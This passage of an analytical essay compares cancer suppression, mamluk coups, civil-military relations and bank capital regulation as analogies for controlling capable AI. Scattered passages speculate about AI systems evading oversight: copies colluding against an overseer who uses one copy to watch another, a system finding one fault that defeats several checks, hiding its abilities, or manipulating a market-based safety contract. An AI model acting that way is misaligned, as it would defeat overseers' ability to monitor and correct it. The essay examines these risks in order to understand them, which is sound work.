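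Biologists probably underestimate how often suppression of a selfish gene comes too late, because they mostly study the populations that survived. The geneticist Sergey Gershenson, who described a sperm-killing X chromosome in 1928, pointed out that such a chromosome could drive a population extinct by leaving too few males.

A gene that silences a selfish element is much the same kind of thing as the element, so suppression in the genome, even when it works, is not a case of a weaker party controlling a stronger one. The majority of genes succeeds because it is larger and because each suppressor needs to recognise only one target.

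### A tumour evolves within one lifetime

Cancer comes closer to a real capability gap. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and start with the same genes, but copying errors and damage introduce mutations as they divide. A cell whose mutations let it divide more often leaves more descendants inside the body, so natural selection favours it there, even though its descendants will die with the host. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation among cells: limiting their own division, dying when they should, doing specialised work, sharing resources and maintaining their surroundings.

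A tumour can evolve faster than the body's inherited defences, which change only over generations. Nunney (2012), in *The real war on cancer*, points out that a tumour quickly accumulates genetic variation and can evolve to avoid the body's defences, while the body has "no evolutionary options" in the same period. The immune system narrows this gap somewhat, because it can multiply the cells that recognise a new target. But a tumour can evolve around this response too, for instance by displaying fewer of the surface molecules that immune cells inspect.

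The defences act at different stages. Before a cell divides, checkpoint proteins halt the process if its DNA is damaged, which gives the cell time for repairs. If the damage is too severe, the cell can kill itself through programmed cell death. The structure of tissues limits what a mutant cell can do if it survives both defences. In the lining of the gut, long-lived stem cells occupy protected niches and produce the working cells, which the body sheds after a few days. A mutation in a working cell therefore usually disappears with it. Membranes between tissues also block cells from spreading. Immune cells circulate through the body and kill some of the abnormal cells they find. People with suppressed immune systems develop certain cancers more often, which shows that the immune system helps prevent them.

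Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, groups these defences as ways of enforcing a "social contract" among cells, while stressing that cells have no intentions and do not negotiate. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to enforcement. Even though nearly all the cells have almost the same genes, their cooperation depends on mechanisms that stop or kill those that break the rules.

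### Why several checks outperform one

Nunney's model shows how much protection these layers can give. In its simplest form, the model assumes that a tissue has C cells, each cell line divides K times over a lifetime, and each division has a small chance u of causing a particular mutation. A given cell line's chance of acquiring that mutation is then about uK. If cancer requires M different mutations that occur independently in the same line, the expected number of cancerous lines in the tissue is about C × (uK)ᴹ.

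Take a tissue of 100 million cells with 1,000 divisions per line and a one-in-a-million chance of each mutation per division. A given line then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing any particular check. If one mutation disables one check, the number of checks makes this difference:

| Independent checks | Expected number of cancerous cell lines | Chance of cancer in the tissue |
|---|---|---|
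| 1 | 100,000 | practically certain |
| 2 | 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 0.1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single check could match four only if it failed in no more than one cell line in a trillion, a billion times less often than each of the four. If checks fail independently, adding mediocre ones is therefore much easier than perfecting one.

Suppose instead that one mutation disables two of the four checks. Three mutations are now enough, so the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10, although the tissue still appears to have four checks. In real cells, for example, losing the gene *TP53* weakens two checks at once, because the gene helps both to halt division after DNA damage and to trigger programmed cell death.

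Other mutations make the remaining checks more likely to fail without disabling them directly. Damage to DNA repair genes raises the rate of further mutations. If the mutation rate in the example were ten times higher throughout the tissue, an average of one cancerous line would get past the four checks, and the chance of cancer would be about 63 percent. An early mutation may also let a cell multiply slightly. Once there are 100 copies of the cell, the next mutation is about 100 times as likely to occur in one of them. Nunney accounts for this growth by raising the mutation rates in the model.

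Retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of young children, is the clearest example of a cancer with few genetic safeguards against it. A single gene, *RB1*, suppresses it, and the cancer develops only after a cell loses both copies. Nunney calculates that one such gene is enough to protect a tissue only if the tissue has fewer than about ten million cells and they mostly stop dividing once it has grown, as in the retina. If a child inherits one damaged copy, one further mutation in any retinal cell can cause the disease, so the risk is much higher. Most adult cancers seem to require more mutations. For several of them, the death rate rises with about the fifth or sixth power of age, as the model predicts if six or seven mutations are necessary.

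The model's predictions about body size also hold within species. It predicts proportionally more cancer in people with more cells, and an analysis of 11 large studies found that risk rises by about 10 percent in men and 14 percent in women for every 10 centimetres of height. Larger dogs have more cells, which raises their risk, but they also live shorter lives, which lowers it. A 60-kilogram dog typically dies two years sooner than a 35-kilogram dog, and with three mutations the model predicts 94 percent of the smaller dog's lifetime risk. A 5-kilogram dog lives longer than either but should have only 26 percent of the 35-kilogram dog's risk. Records from 82 breeds show this pattern, with cancer deaths fairly level among large breeds and much lower among small ones.

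### Lifetime risk and Peto's paradox

These defences fail often. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one person in five develops cancer during their lifetime, and that about one man in nine and one woman in twelve die of it. The defences are better at protecting reproduction, since cancer is rare before and during the years when people have children. Natural selection only weakly favours preventing it afterwards. This leaves a specification gap, because the defences evolved to protect reproduction, but people also want to live into old age.

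It is surprising that whales and elephants survive at all, given how many cells they have that could become cancerous. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that a man has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least 30 times as long, but is not much more likely to get cancer. Biologists call this mismatch Peto's paradox. If cancer risk rises in proportion to the number of cells and to lifespan raised to a power between four and six, human cells must be roughly a billion to a trillion times more resistant to cancer than mouse cells.

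Nunney proposes that natural selection adds defences against cancer as a species becomes larger or longer-lived. At first its members get more cancer, so any gene that prevents early deaths from it spreads. Laboratory studies have found some of these extra defences. Researchers can make mouse connective-tissue cells divide indefinitely by disrupting two molecular pathways, but human cells require six. Capybaras and beavers, the largest rodents, have almost completely switched off telomerase in their body tissues. This enzyme lets cells divide without limit. The two species are only distantly related, so they must have evolved the change separately.

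Elephants have become the standard example of cancer suppression. People have one *TP53* gene, with a copy from each parent. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* reports that elephants have 20 such genes, or 40 copies, which makes it much harder for a cell to lose every copy. But a mutation that blocked something all the genes depend on would affect all of them, so they are not 20 independent checks.

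Several studies in 2025 disputed whether Peto's paradox exists. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles. It found that larger species have more malignant tumours and concluded that the paradox is false. Asian elephants had fewer than expected for their size, but not exceptionally few. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly also had less cancer than others of the same weight, which Butler and colleagues took as a sign that better defences had evolved along with large bodies.

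Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto never said size made no difference. He asked why cancer increases with size so much less than expected from the number of cells, and the new results still show this smaller increase. They also objected to the measure of evolutionary change, because a lineage that shrank rapidly scores as high as one that grew. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, quantified the first objection. In the data of Butler and colleagues, cancer prevalence rises from about 2.5 to 7 percent as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If each cell carried the same small risk, that increase in mass could take a species from almost no cancer to almost universal cancer.

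The size of the discrepancy depends on the assumptions. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, compared elephants with rock hyraxes, small relatives with about the same cancer rate. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much and lives about three times as long. If risk rises with the sixth power of lifespan, the longer life multiplies it by about another 1,000, so elephants must resist cancer more than a million times better. Lynch gives a figure of about 13 million, but the paper's weights, 4,800 and 3.6 kilograms, yield only about 1.4 million.

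The data are also limited. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several of the same collections with methods better suited to small samples. Heavier mammal species had more malignant tumours but fewer cancer deaths, and both estimates were very uncertain. With fewer than 25 post-mortems, it is hard to tell a species with a 10 percent cancer rate from one with none. Nearly all the animals lived in zoos, where they may die of different causes than in the wild.

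The disagreement is largely about what the word "paradox" means. All sides accept that cancer increases far less than the number of cells, so large animals must have better defences per cell. This makes cancer one of the few cases where control has kept up with a growing problem. But the problem grew because large animals have more cells and those cells have more time to mutate, not because a whale's cells are individually more capable than a mouse's.

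### Shared fate and discarded failures

These examples meet one condition of the test for a solution unusually well, because the body controls the defences it relies on. Immune cells can kill, multiply and travel, much as cancer cells can, but the body subjects them to the same checkpoints and programmed death as other cells. Immune cells that escape these controls can give rise to leukaemia or lymphoma.

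This works partly because the body's parts mostly depend on the same sperm or eggs to pass on their genes. An immune cell that kills a tumour cell leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals, but it protects sperm or eggs that carry almost exactly the same genes, so the genes behind this behaviour spread. Conflict appears where this link is weaker. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own genes, usually inherited only from the mother. In many plants, mitochondrial mutations stop the plant from making pollen, which would not have carried them, and genes in the nucleus have evolved to restore it. The link can also break completely, as in a dog tumour that spreads between animals during mating and has outlived its original host by thousands of years.

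People and AI systems have no comparable link. Companies keep the models that customers like and retire the others, but this rewards an AI system only for being useful in ways that customers can observe. Copies of the same model are more like the cells of one body. If anything, shared fate should lead the copies to cooperate with each other, which would be a problem for an overseer who uses one copy to watch another. The copies also would not provide independent checks, because any weakness in the model would probably affect both.

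The way these defences evolved is even harder to imitate. Over more than half a billion years, countless animals died of tumours before they could reproduce, but each death left the rest of the population alive. A society can learn in this way from small, frequent failures, as it has from aircraft accidents, but not from a permanent one that affects everyone.

Several independent checks are better than one even without shared fate, so overseers can apply this principle directly. But multiplying the checks' failure probabilities to estimate the overall risk assumes that failures are accidental. A tumour depends on random mutations to get past the checks, whereas an intelligent system could look for one fault that disables several of them, which would make the estimate unreliable.

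### A proposal to align AI the way bodies align cells

Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) argue in *From Cancer to AI Alignment* that cancer cells are no more selfish than other cells but "just have smaller selves". They describe healthy cells as a network, exchanging electrical and chemical signals partly through channels called gap junctions. The network holds a pattern for the whole tissue, such as the shape of a limb, and its signals control when each cell grows and stops growing. A cell that loses its connection to the network also loses access to the pattern. It then returns to the aims of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its environment.

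Their central concept is the "cognitive light cone", the size of the largest goal that an agent can pursue. A single cell regulates little more than its own chemistry, while cells in a network can rebuild a limb. Lyons and colleagues extend the idea to economics. An externality is usually defined as a cost that one party imposes on another without agreement, such as noise from a neighbour. They redefine it as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. Like electrical signals in a body, prices in an economy pass on information about others' needs and give everyone a reason to respond. On this view, aligning AI mainly means connecting AI systems to such signals, rather than giving them the right values.

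They suggest doing this with an "alignment compiler" based on markets. It is modeled on a proposal for central banks in which traders bet on future economic growth and the bank adjusts its policy until their bets match its growth target. An AI version might use a contract that pays out according to the number of serious AI accidents next year. If traders expected too many accidents, the contract's price would rise above its target and automatically trigger stricter rules until the price fell back. An AI system that had information about a hidden danger could profit by buying the contract, which would reveal that information.

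The biology is the first weak point in Lyons and colleagues' argument. They cite experiments, mostly in frogs, in which changing the electrical state of cells prevented or reversed tumours, and others in which a physical barrier between cells promoted tumours without any prior mutation. Signals between cells evidently matter, but the relation between cancer and age and the inheritance of retinoblastoma fit an account based on accumulated mutations. Lyons and colleagues accept that mutations can cause the disconnection between cells, and restoring a signal may not help if a mutation has destroyed the cell's ability to respond. They also say little about enforcement. Healthy bodies also use checkpoints, programmed cell death and immune surveillance, and the evidence for these suggests that signals alone would not be enough to suppress cancer.

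The concept of a light cone also does not separate the size of a goal from whose goal it is. A cell in a network works for the body because it responds to the body's pattern and has almost the same genes as the other cells. An AI system could pursue enormous goals and take account of every effect on people, yet still pursue something they do not want. Similarly, a conqueror who studies a country closely before invading it has a large light cone but does not share its people's goals. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that agents can choose to leave a collective, and say the challenge is to induce them to join and stay. If a system could do better by leaving, inducing it to stay is the original control problem.

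The market encourages honesty only in traders who want the payout and cannot gain more by misleading others. An AI system able to cause accidents could buy the contract and then cause them. One that wanted looser rules could sell the contract to make the future look safe, accepting a loss on the trade to gain more freedom. Lyons and colleagues report no experiment or simulation that tests their mechanism with such traders. A contract on the permanent loss of human control also could not reward anyone for an accurate warning, because by the time the payout was due, nobody could make the losing traders pay.

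## Rulers and the armies that protect them

Soldiers can overthrow their ruler and survive, often better off, whereas an immune cell dies with the body it protects. This creates what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow that ruler. Machiavelli similarly warned princes that an able mercenary captain would seek his own greatness and an inept one would lose the war.

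In this case the ruler is the overseer and the army is the system. The gap in force is about as wide as it can be, since a united army that turned on its ruler would nearly always win. Commanders also usually know more than the ruler about war and the enemy. In other respects the two sides are much closer, because generals are no cleverer on average than politicians and have less practice at politics.

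### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Mamluks were soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as slaves, and the Arabic word means "owned". Nearly all Islamic societies had them at some time between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, according to Northrup's *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390* (2008). A boy brought to Egypt from the steppes north of the Black Sea had no relatives there and no claim to the throne, so his master could expect him to be more dependent, and so more loyal, than a prince or a tribal chief.

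Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, had good reason to want such soldiers. He belonged to the Ayyubids, Saladin's dynasty, whose princes often fought one another. Before he won Egypt, most of his army deserted him in Syria and a cousin imprisoned him. According to Levanoni's *Shajar al-Durr*, he then bought Turkish mamluks in large numbers and gave them high military posts. He abandoned the earlier Ayyubid custom of mixing ethnic groups in the army and administration to maintain a balance and keep the army loyal.

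Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade under Louis IX was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been a slave herself, hid his death until she had secured support for his son Turanshah. At first she told only the eunuch in charge of al-Salih's mamluks. Turanshah reached the army in February 1250 and began to give his own followers the best positions. When drunk, he would slice the tips off candles with his sword and call out the name of one of his father's commanders at each stroke.

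In early May, a few weeks after the Egyptians captured Louis, the mamluks killed Turanshah. They made Shajar al-Durr sultana, and about three months later replaced her with Aybak, a mamluk commander whom she had married. A child from the old dynasty then reigned in name until the mamluks defeated the dynasty's supporters in Syria.

### An army that chose its own members

After 1250, the army that had served the Ayyubid ruling elite was itself the ruling elite, and sultans came from its ranks. *A Turning Point in Mamluk History* (Levanoni 1995) reconstructs how the army recruited and trained soldiers under Baybars and Qalawun, two of al-Salih's former mamluks who ruled for most of the years from 1260 to 1290.

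Traders brought boys to Egypt and had to offer the best to the sultan before selling the rest to his emirs, or commanders. A boy studied the Quran and Muslim practice until he was nearly adult, then learned archery and how to use a spear. Training took several years. Instructors inspected the boys constantly, punished them severely and dressed them in plain cotton and linen. Much of this was meant to create *khushdashiyya*, a bond among mamluks of the same household that included loyalty to their master.

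The master then freed the young man and took him into his service. A new soldier began in minor jobs at three dinars, which rose to ten as he took on better ones. An average soldier in the regular cavalry received about sixty dinars a month from land. Promotion was slow even for favourites. An adviser suggested giving the low command rank of emir of ten to Salar, a mamluk who later became viceroy of Egypt. Qalawun replied that a country where Salar held that rank would be no country at all.

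The sons of mamluks were freeborn Muslims, so the system excluded them in principle, and the army had to keep buying foreigners. In theory this prevented any family from accumulating power. *Sultanates* notes that many sultans still tried to leave the throne to a son, although most of these heirs were puppets of senior emirs. Qalawun's descendants held the throne for much of the fourteenth century. Levanoni (2009) finds in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* that the Mamluks were ambiguous about the rules of succession.

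The Mamluks kept power as a class until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, but individual sultans were much less secure. In the first ten years, three rulers came to power, each after the murder of the one before. Baybars, who had taken the throne by murder, once had a favourite young mamluk flogged for failing to return the greetings of senior officers, explaining that he needed to keep the officers' trust. He had been one of them, and each of them could imagine taking his place.

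### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI

The story resembles a common fear about AI. A ruler acquires servants who fight better than anyone else, trains them to be loyal and gives them more and more of the state to run. They obey until a crisis, when they kill the heir, take power and start training their own successors. One could argue that if intensive training failed to secure the loyalty of human beings, it may also fail with AI systems that help build the next generation.

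The evidence about training is too weak for this argument. The detailed accounts describe the system after the coup, under Baybars and Qalawun, and two of the fullest are by the historian al-Maqrizi, who died in 1442, almost two centuries after the coup. Al-Salih ruled Egypt for only nine years, so the mamluks he bought there had at most nine years of training and service when he died. Their upbringing may have been similar to that of later mamluks, but we cannot conclude from Turanshah's murder that a mature system for producing loyalty broke down.

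Historians also disagree about how loyal and united al-Salih's mamluks were. Levanoni writes that they stayed faithful during his imprisonment, but Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, follows a medieval account in which most of them abandoned him. The Bahriyya was the regiment al-Salih created in Egypt, and later writers credited it with defeating the French and founding the new state. Lev found little mention of it in the sources for al-Salih's reign. He thinks the chronicler Ibn Wasil exaggerated its role to present the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs. In Lev's view, the mamluk corps of the 1250s were small, fragmented groups of "rootless desperados", which is hard to reconcile with a disciplined class waiting for a chance to take power.

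The mamluks who murdered Turanshah were loyal to his father, al-Salih, who had bought them, and to one another, but Turanshah was an outsider to both relationships. A new sultan normally promoted his own mamluks, so al-Salih's men stood to lose their positions and perhaps their lives. Levanoni writes that they felt morally justified in killing Turanshah because they were preserving their master's form of government. Al-Salih's dynasty needed mamluks whose loyalty would pass to his heir, but his household had made them loyal to him personally. This is a specification gap, and an AI system could have a similar one if its training made it serve its current developers but resist the people who later took over from them.

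A single takeover is also weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. Slave soldiers served Muslim rulers for a thousand years, and a fair estimate would have to include all the rulers they protected. It would also have to include other failures, such as in 861, when the caliph al-Mutawakkil's Turkish guards murdered him.

After the Mamluks took power, they defeated the Mongols in 1260, and Cairo became one of the richest cities in the world. They had practical reasons to keep their subjects alive and productive, since they lived on those subjects' taxes and harvests and needed to be accepted by them as defenders of Islam. A ruling class of machines might not have such reasons, so the Mamluks' record may offer little reassurance.

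The comparison is most convincing on recruitment. Al-Salih could at least decide which soldiers to buy and whom to promote. After 1250 the army made those decisions, and no civilian group in Egypt regained control of them for more than two and a half centuries.

### When a coup pays

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a dangerous enemy makes a coup less attractive, because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. If this effect is left out, the guardianship dilemma seems to imply that rulers are in most danger when a serious enemy forces them to build a large army.

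In their model, a force with competence k and resources m beats an opponent with resources n with probability km/(km + n). The ruler chooses a general and decides how much to give the army. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, a force from outside the government, such as invaders or rebels, attacks whoever is in power. Ruling is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. Loyal service is worth b if the regime survives, and attempting a coup lowers the general's utility by c.

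A loyal general needs only to beat the threat, and so expects P(beats threat) × b. A rebel has to beat both the ruler and the threat, and expects P(beats threat) × P(beats ruler) − c. A coup therefore pays when

P(beats threat) × [P(beats ruler) − b] > c.

Suppose the general has a competence of 1 and resources of 3, the ruler's own defences are 1, loyalty is worth 0.4 and a coup costs 0.1. The general would beat the ruler with probability 3/4, so the term in brackets is 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. If the threat has size 1, the general would also beat it with probability 3/4. The left side is then 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.2625, which is more than 0.1, so the general rebels. If the threat has size 9, the general would beat it with probability 3/12. The left side falls to 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, so the general stays loyal. With these values, the general stays loyal whenever the threat is larger than 7.5.

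A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always set a budget that keeps the army loyal. In this example, a general facing a threat of 1 stays loyal with resources of up to about 1.35. Coups never happen in this version of the model, because a ruler who foresees one gives the army less. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that military strength alone cannot explain real coups, which they attribute to unequal information, since generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do.

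A ruler who cannot tell whether the threat is 1 or 9 has to choose a budget anyway. With the same numbers, the results are:

| Army's resources | If the threat is 1 | If the threat is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | General loyal, ruler survives with 57% probability | General loyal, ruler survives with 13% probability |
| 3 | General rebels, ruler survives with 19% probability | General loyal, ruler survives with 25% probability |

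The small budget prevents a coup but leaves the country almost defenceless against a large threat. The larger budget nearly doubles the ruler's chances against a large threat, but if the threat turns out to be small, the money has funded a coup. The 19 percent is a 25 percent chance of defeating the general multiplied by a 75 percent chance of then beating the threat. If these were the only options and money did not matter, the ruler should choose the larger budget only when more than about 75 percent sure that the threat is large. The ruler could not settle the question by asking the general, because a general who wanted to rebel would also say the threat was large.

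McMahon and Slantchev's own analysis of the ruler's choice also includes the cost of the army and assumes a general more competent than the ruler, but its results follow the same pattern. A ruler who expects a small threat keeps the army weak, while one who expects a large threat accepts some risk of a coup but often still gives the army less than it needs.

### Threats that do and do not produce loyalty

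The two most important murders in early Mamluk history fit the model fairly well. The mamluks killed Turanshah after they had defeated the French. In 1260 the sultan Qutuz led them to victory over the Mongols at Ayn Jalut, and Baybars and other conspirators killed him soon afterwards. In both cases a strong army no longer faced its most urgent enemy. Turanshah had also threatened the commanders' positions, so they had less to gain by staying loyal. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that the sudden end of a threat may endanger rulers so much that some prefer to prolong a conflict.

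Some statistical studies found that coups were less common during wars and international crises. One interpretation is that fighting makes the size of the threat obvious to everyone, while in a long peace rulers and generals may come to disagree about it. But the studies did not measure such disagreement. Coups may instead be rarer in wartime because an army at the front has fewer soldiers near the capital and less time for plotting.

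Some coups happen because of a war. McMahon and Slantchev cite Mali, where soldiers overthrew the president in March 2012 during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters in the north, to show that a threat outlasts a coup. The rebels took the main northern towns within weeks. But the case also shows that a serious threat may not deter a coup. The soldiers complained that the government had sent them to fight without enough weapons, and officers in Burkina Faso gave similar reasons for two coups in 2022, during an Islamist insurgency. McMahon and Slantchev's model cannot account for this motive because it assumes that a general has the same chance of beating the threat whether he stays loyal or seizes power. If officers believe that the ruler is losing the war, a larger threat may make them more likely to stage a coup.

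### A more capable general

As the capability gap widens, it takes a larger threat to keep the general in the example from rebelling. With the same resources, the threat must be at least 7.5 when the general's competence is 1, 21 when it is 2, and 140 when it is 10.

The ruler can prevent this by cutting the budget, because only the product of competence and resources affects who wins. A general ten times as competent gets a tenth of the resources. Against a threat of 1, the product must stay below about 1.35 however competent the general is. The ruler therefore keeps control despite the wider gap, but the general's extra competence only saves money and adds no protection.

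To set the right budget, the ruler must know how competent the general is. McMahon and Slantchev assume that he does, but they also describe how Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, wrongly thought that loyal members of his Baath party would make good commanders. After he invaded Iran in 1980, their slow advance gave the Iranians time to organise, and he replaced many of these commanders. He could not have tested their ability as well in peacetime. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general would also have a reason to hide his ability, since a ruler who underestimated it would set the budget too high. Any system whose overseer restricted it in proportion to its known ability would have the same reason to hide that ability.

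McMahon and Slantchev dispute the common scholarly argument that rulers choose incompetent generals because they make less dangerous rebels. They argue that a ruler can get the same safety more cheaply by hiring an able general and giving him fewer resources. They traced 27 senior Iraqi commanders from the last two years of the war with Iran. After the war, eleven kept their posts and eight were promoted. Even if Saddam purged the four whose fate is unknown, he kept 76 percent of those still alive. This counts against the idea that he valued competence only during war, although one ruler's choices over a few years are weak evidence for a general rule.

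Rulers can also make loyalty more valuable. In the example, a general facing a threat of 1 stays loyal if the value of loyal service rises from 0.4 to at least 0.62. Many regimes have tried this by drawing officers from groups that do well under the existing order, such as white people in South Africa under apartheid. Syria under the Assad family gave its advanced T-72 tanks first to units whose commanders came from the family's own Alawite minority. As the gap grows, loyal service has to be worth more. If the general were sure to defeat both the ruler and the threat, he would gain from a coup unless b and c together came to at least 1. With c at 0.1, loyal service would have to be worth 90 percent as much as ruling.

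### Armies that stand aside

In this model, a general who does not rebel always fights for the ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that armies can also betray a ruler by letting an uprising or rebellion succeed. In Paine's account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the old one.

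The option of standing aside can reverse the effect of a large threat. In the example, a loyal general expects a payoff of 0.3 when the threat is 1 and only 0.1 when it is 9. If the new rulers would leave the army enough income and status to be worth 0.2, the general would stand aside when the threat is 9, where McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts loyalty. If the rebels would destroy the army, standing aside would be worth nothing and the general would stay loyal. Paine accordingly finds that only radical movements, which endanger everyone in the regime's elite, make a competent army loyal.

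A ruler can fall because the army refuses to suppress protests, even if it never attacks the ruler. In 2011 the Egyptian army declined to crush the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, who resigned after 18 days, and the generals kept their position. In August 2024 the Bangladeshi army would not shoot protesters to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. An overseer who watches only for signs of rebellion would miss this kind of failure, because the system only has to stop protecting the overseer when protection is needed.

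### How often armies seize power

McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9 percent of all leadership changes. In dictatorships, coups accounted for more than two thirds of unconstitutional leadership changes between 1945 and 2002, so the army was a greater danger to most modern dictators than rebels, crowds or foreign invaders.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, about half of them successful. There were roughly 145 independent countries on average, so between two and three percent of them had a successful coup each year. The rate fell to about one percent a year from 2020 to the end of 2025, when soldiers took power eleven times: twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and once each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. In Madagascar, in October 2025,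 an army unit joined the protesters against the president and then took power a few days later, so the same soldiers betrayed him in both of the ways Paine describes.

Countries differ widely from these averages. Coups are much more common in poor countries and in those that have recently had one, and all eleven recent cases were in Africa or South-East Asia. Soldiers have not overthrown the government of Britain, Sweden or the United States in the past century, although each country's army could easily have defeated the politicians' bodyguards.

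### Why soldiers in stable democracies obey

Democracies use several of the same methods as dictators. Parliaments approve the military budget each year, and civilians appoint and dismiss the most senior officers. Many countries divide their forces among separate services and police. A few have abolished their armies, as Costa Rica did after its civil war in 1948, but only countries with little to fear from their neighbours have this option.

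Stable democracies differ most from al-Salih's Egypt in how they handle succession. A new president or prime minister does not normally replace the officer corps with personal followers. Officers keep their ranks, pay and pensions whoever wins the election, so in the model's terms the value of loyalty does not fall sharply when the leader changes. Officers are also not expected to be loyal to a particular person. American officers, for example, swear to support the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president.

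An oath to a constitution does not settle what officers should do if an elected leader gives an order that may break the law. Adolph raises this concern about the second Trump administration in *Loyalty in Crisis*. If officers obey every order, a president could use them against the constitution. If they decide for themselves which orders are lawful, they gain power over elected leaders that civilian control is meant to prevent. Courts and legislatures can settle some of these disputes, but they too depend on soldiers to accept their decisions.

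These rules work largely because it is hard for an army to agree to ignore them. If it did agree, none of them could physically stop it. McMahon and Slantchev model the army as one general but acknowledge that real plotters must recruit in secret, trust one another and win over or neutralise units outside the plot. Most soldiers do not want to be on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Where everyone expects the army to obey the government, a colonel who proposes a coup is likely to be imprisoned.

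In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle appeared on television in his old uniform and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard the speech on transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with officers who had joined the revolt, which collapsed within days. De Gaulle had few reliable troops near Paris, but because he broadcast the order, every soldier in Algeria knew that the others had heard it too.

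Professional training does not seem to be enough to create this expectation. India and Pakistan each took over part of the British Indian Army in 1947, with the same traditions and officers from the same academies. Generals seized power in Pakistan in 1958, 1977 and 1999, but never in India. India was also very poor for most of this period, so wealth cannot fully explain civilian control either. Pakistan began with weaker political parties and a larger army for its size, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Those differences suggest that soldiers are easier to control where civilian institutions already work and the public would resist a military government.

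Civilian control has survived a growing force gap. An army in 1850 had muskets and cannon, while a modern one has tanks, aircraft and sometimes nuclear weapons, yet established democracies have not become more prone to coups. Politicians depended on soldiers who would refuse to join a plot and who were as well armed as the plotters. Under the test set out at the start, this counts as a solution only if the politicians control the soldiers who protect them, but they have something closer to a shared expectation that most of the army will obey.

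Weapons that need few operators could weaken this protection. The generals in Algiers needed thousands of conscripts to drive trucks, guard buildings and carry messages, and each of them could refuse. Someone with a large force of obedient machines would not have to persuade soldiers to take part, so a radio speech urging soldiers to refuse would make no difference.

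## Regulators and the firms they inspect

A supervisor has the power to fine a bank, remove its directors or close it, but the bank knows more about its own business. It has years of records on its borrowers and usually has far more people working on its risk estimates than the supervisor can send to check them. Car makers have a similar advantage in knowledge over the agencies that test their engines.

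### Why banks must hold capital

A bank mostly lends other people's money. Suppose it has lent 100, of which 92 came from depositors and 8 from shareholders. The shareholders' 8 is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If they fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose all 8, and depositors or the government that insured them lose the other 2. Governments set a minimum level of capital because shareholders often want the bank to have less, since they keep the profits while others share any losses larger than the bank's capital.

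A sensible capital minimum is higher for riskier loans. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed in Basel I to multiply each loan by a risk weight before applying the minimum. If the minimum is 8 percent, a loan of 100 with a weight of 100 percent requires 8 of capital, and a loan of 100 with a weight of 50 percent requires 4. Basel I had only five weights. Loans to a sound manufacturer and to a struggling one had the same weight, but the struggling one paid more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to it.

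Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to correct this by letting banks use their own models. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted the estimate into a risk weight. Regulators reasoned that a bank could measure its risks more finely than a rulebook could, and that building the models would help it manage those risks better. But a bank that reported a lower probability also reduced the capital it had to hold.

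Supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and to get separate approval for each portfolio of loans. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the slow pace of these approvals to test whether the estimates were honest. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 of the largest adopted the new approach. For several years, each of these banks had some loans under approved models and others still under the standard weights. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates in the first group affected its capital. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were:

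| | Loans under approved models | Loans under standard weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults per year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults per year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Predictions were too low where they reduced the bank's capital requirement and slightly too high where they did not. An earlier version of the study (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the later version, the shortfall averages 0.8 points and ranges from 0.3 in 2010 to 1.5 in 2008.

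The two groups of borrowers could have differed in ways the models missed, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, with one loan under an approved model and the other under standard weights. Both banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default in the next year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set the bank's capital requirement.

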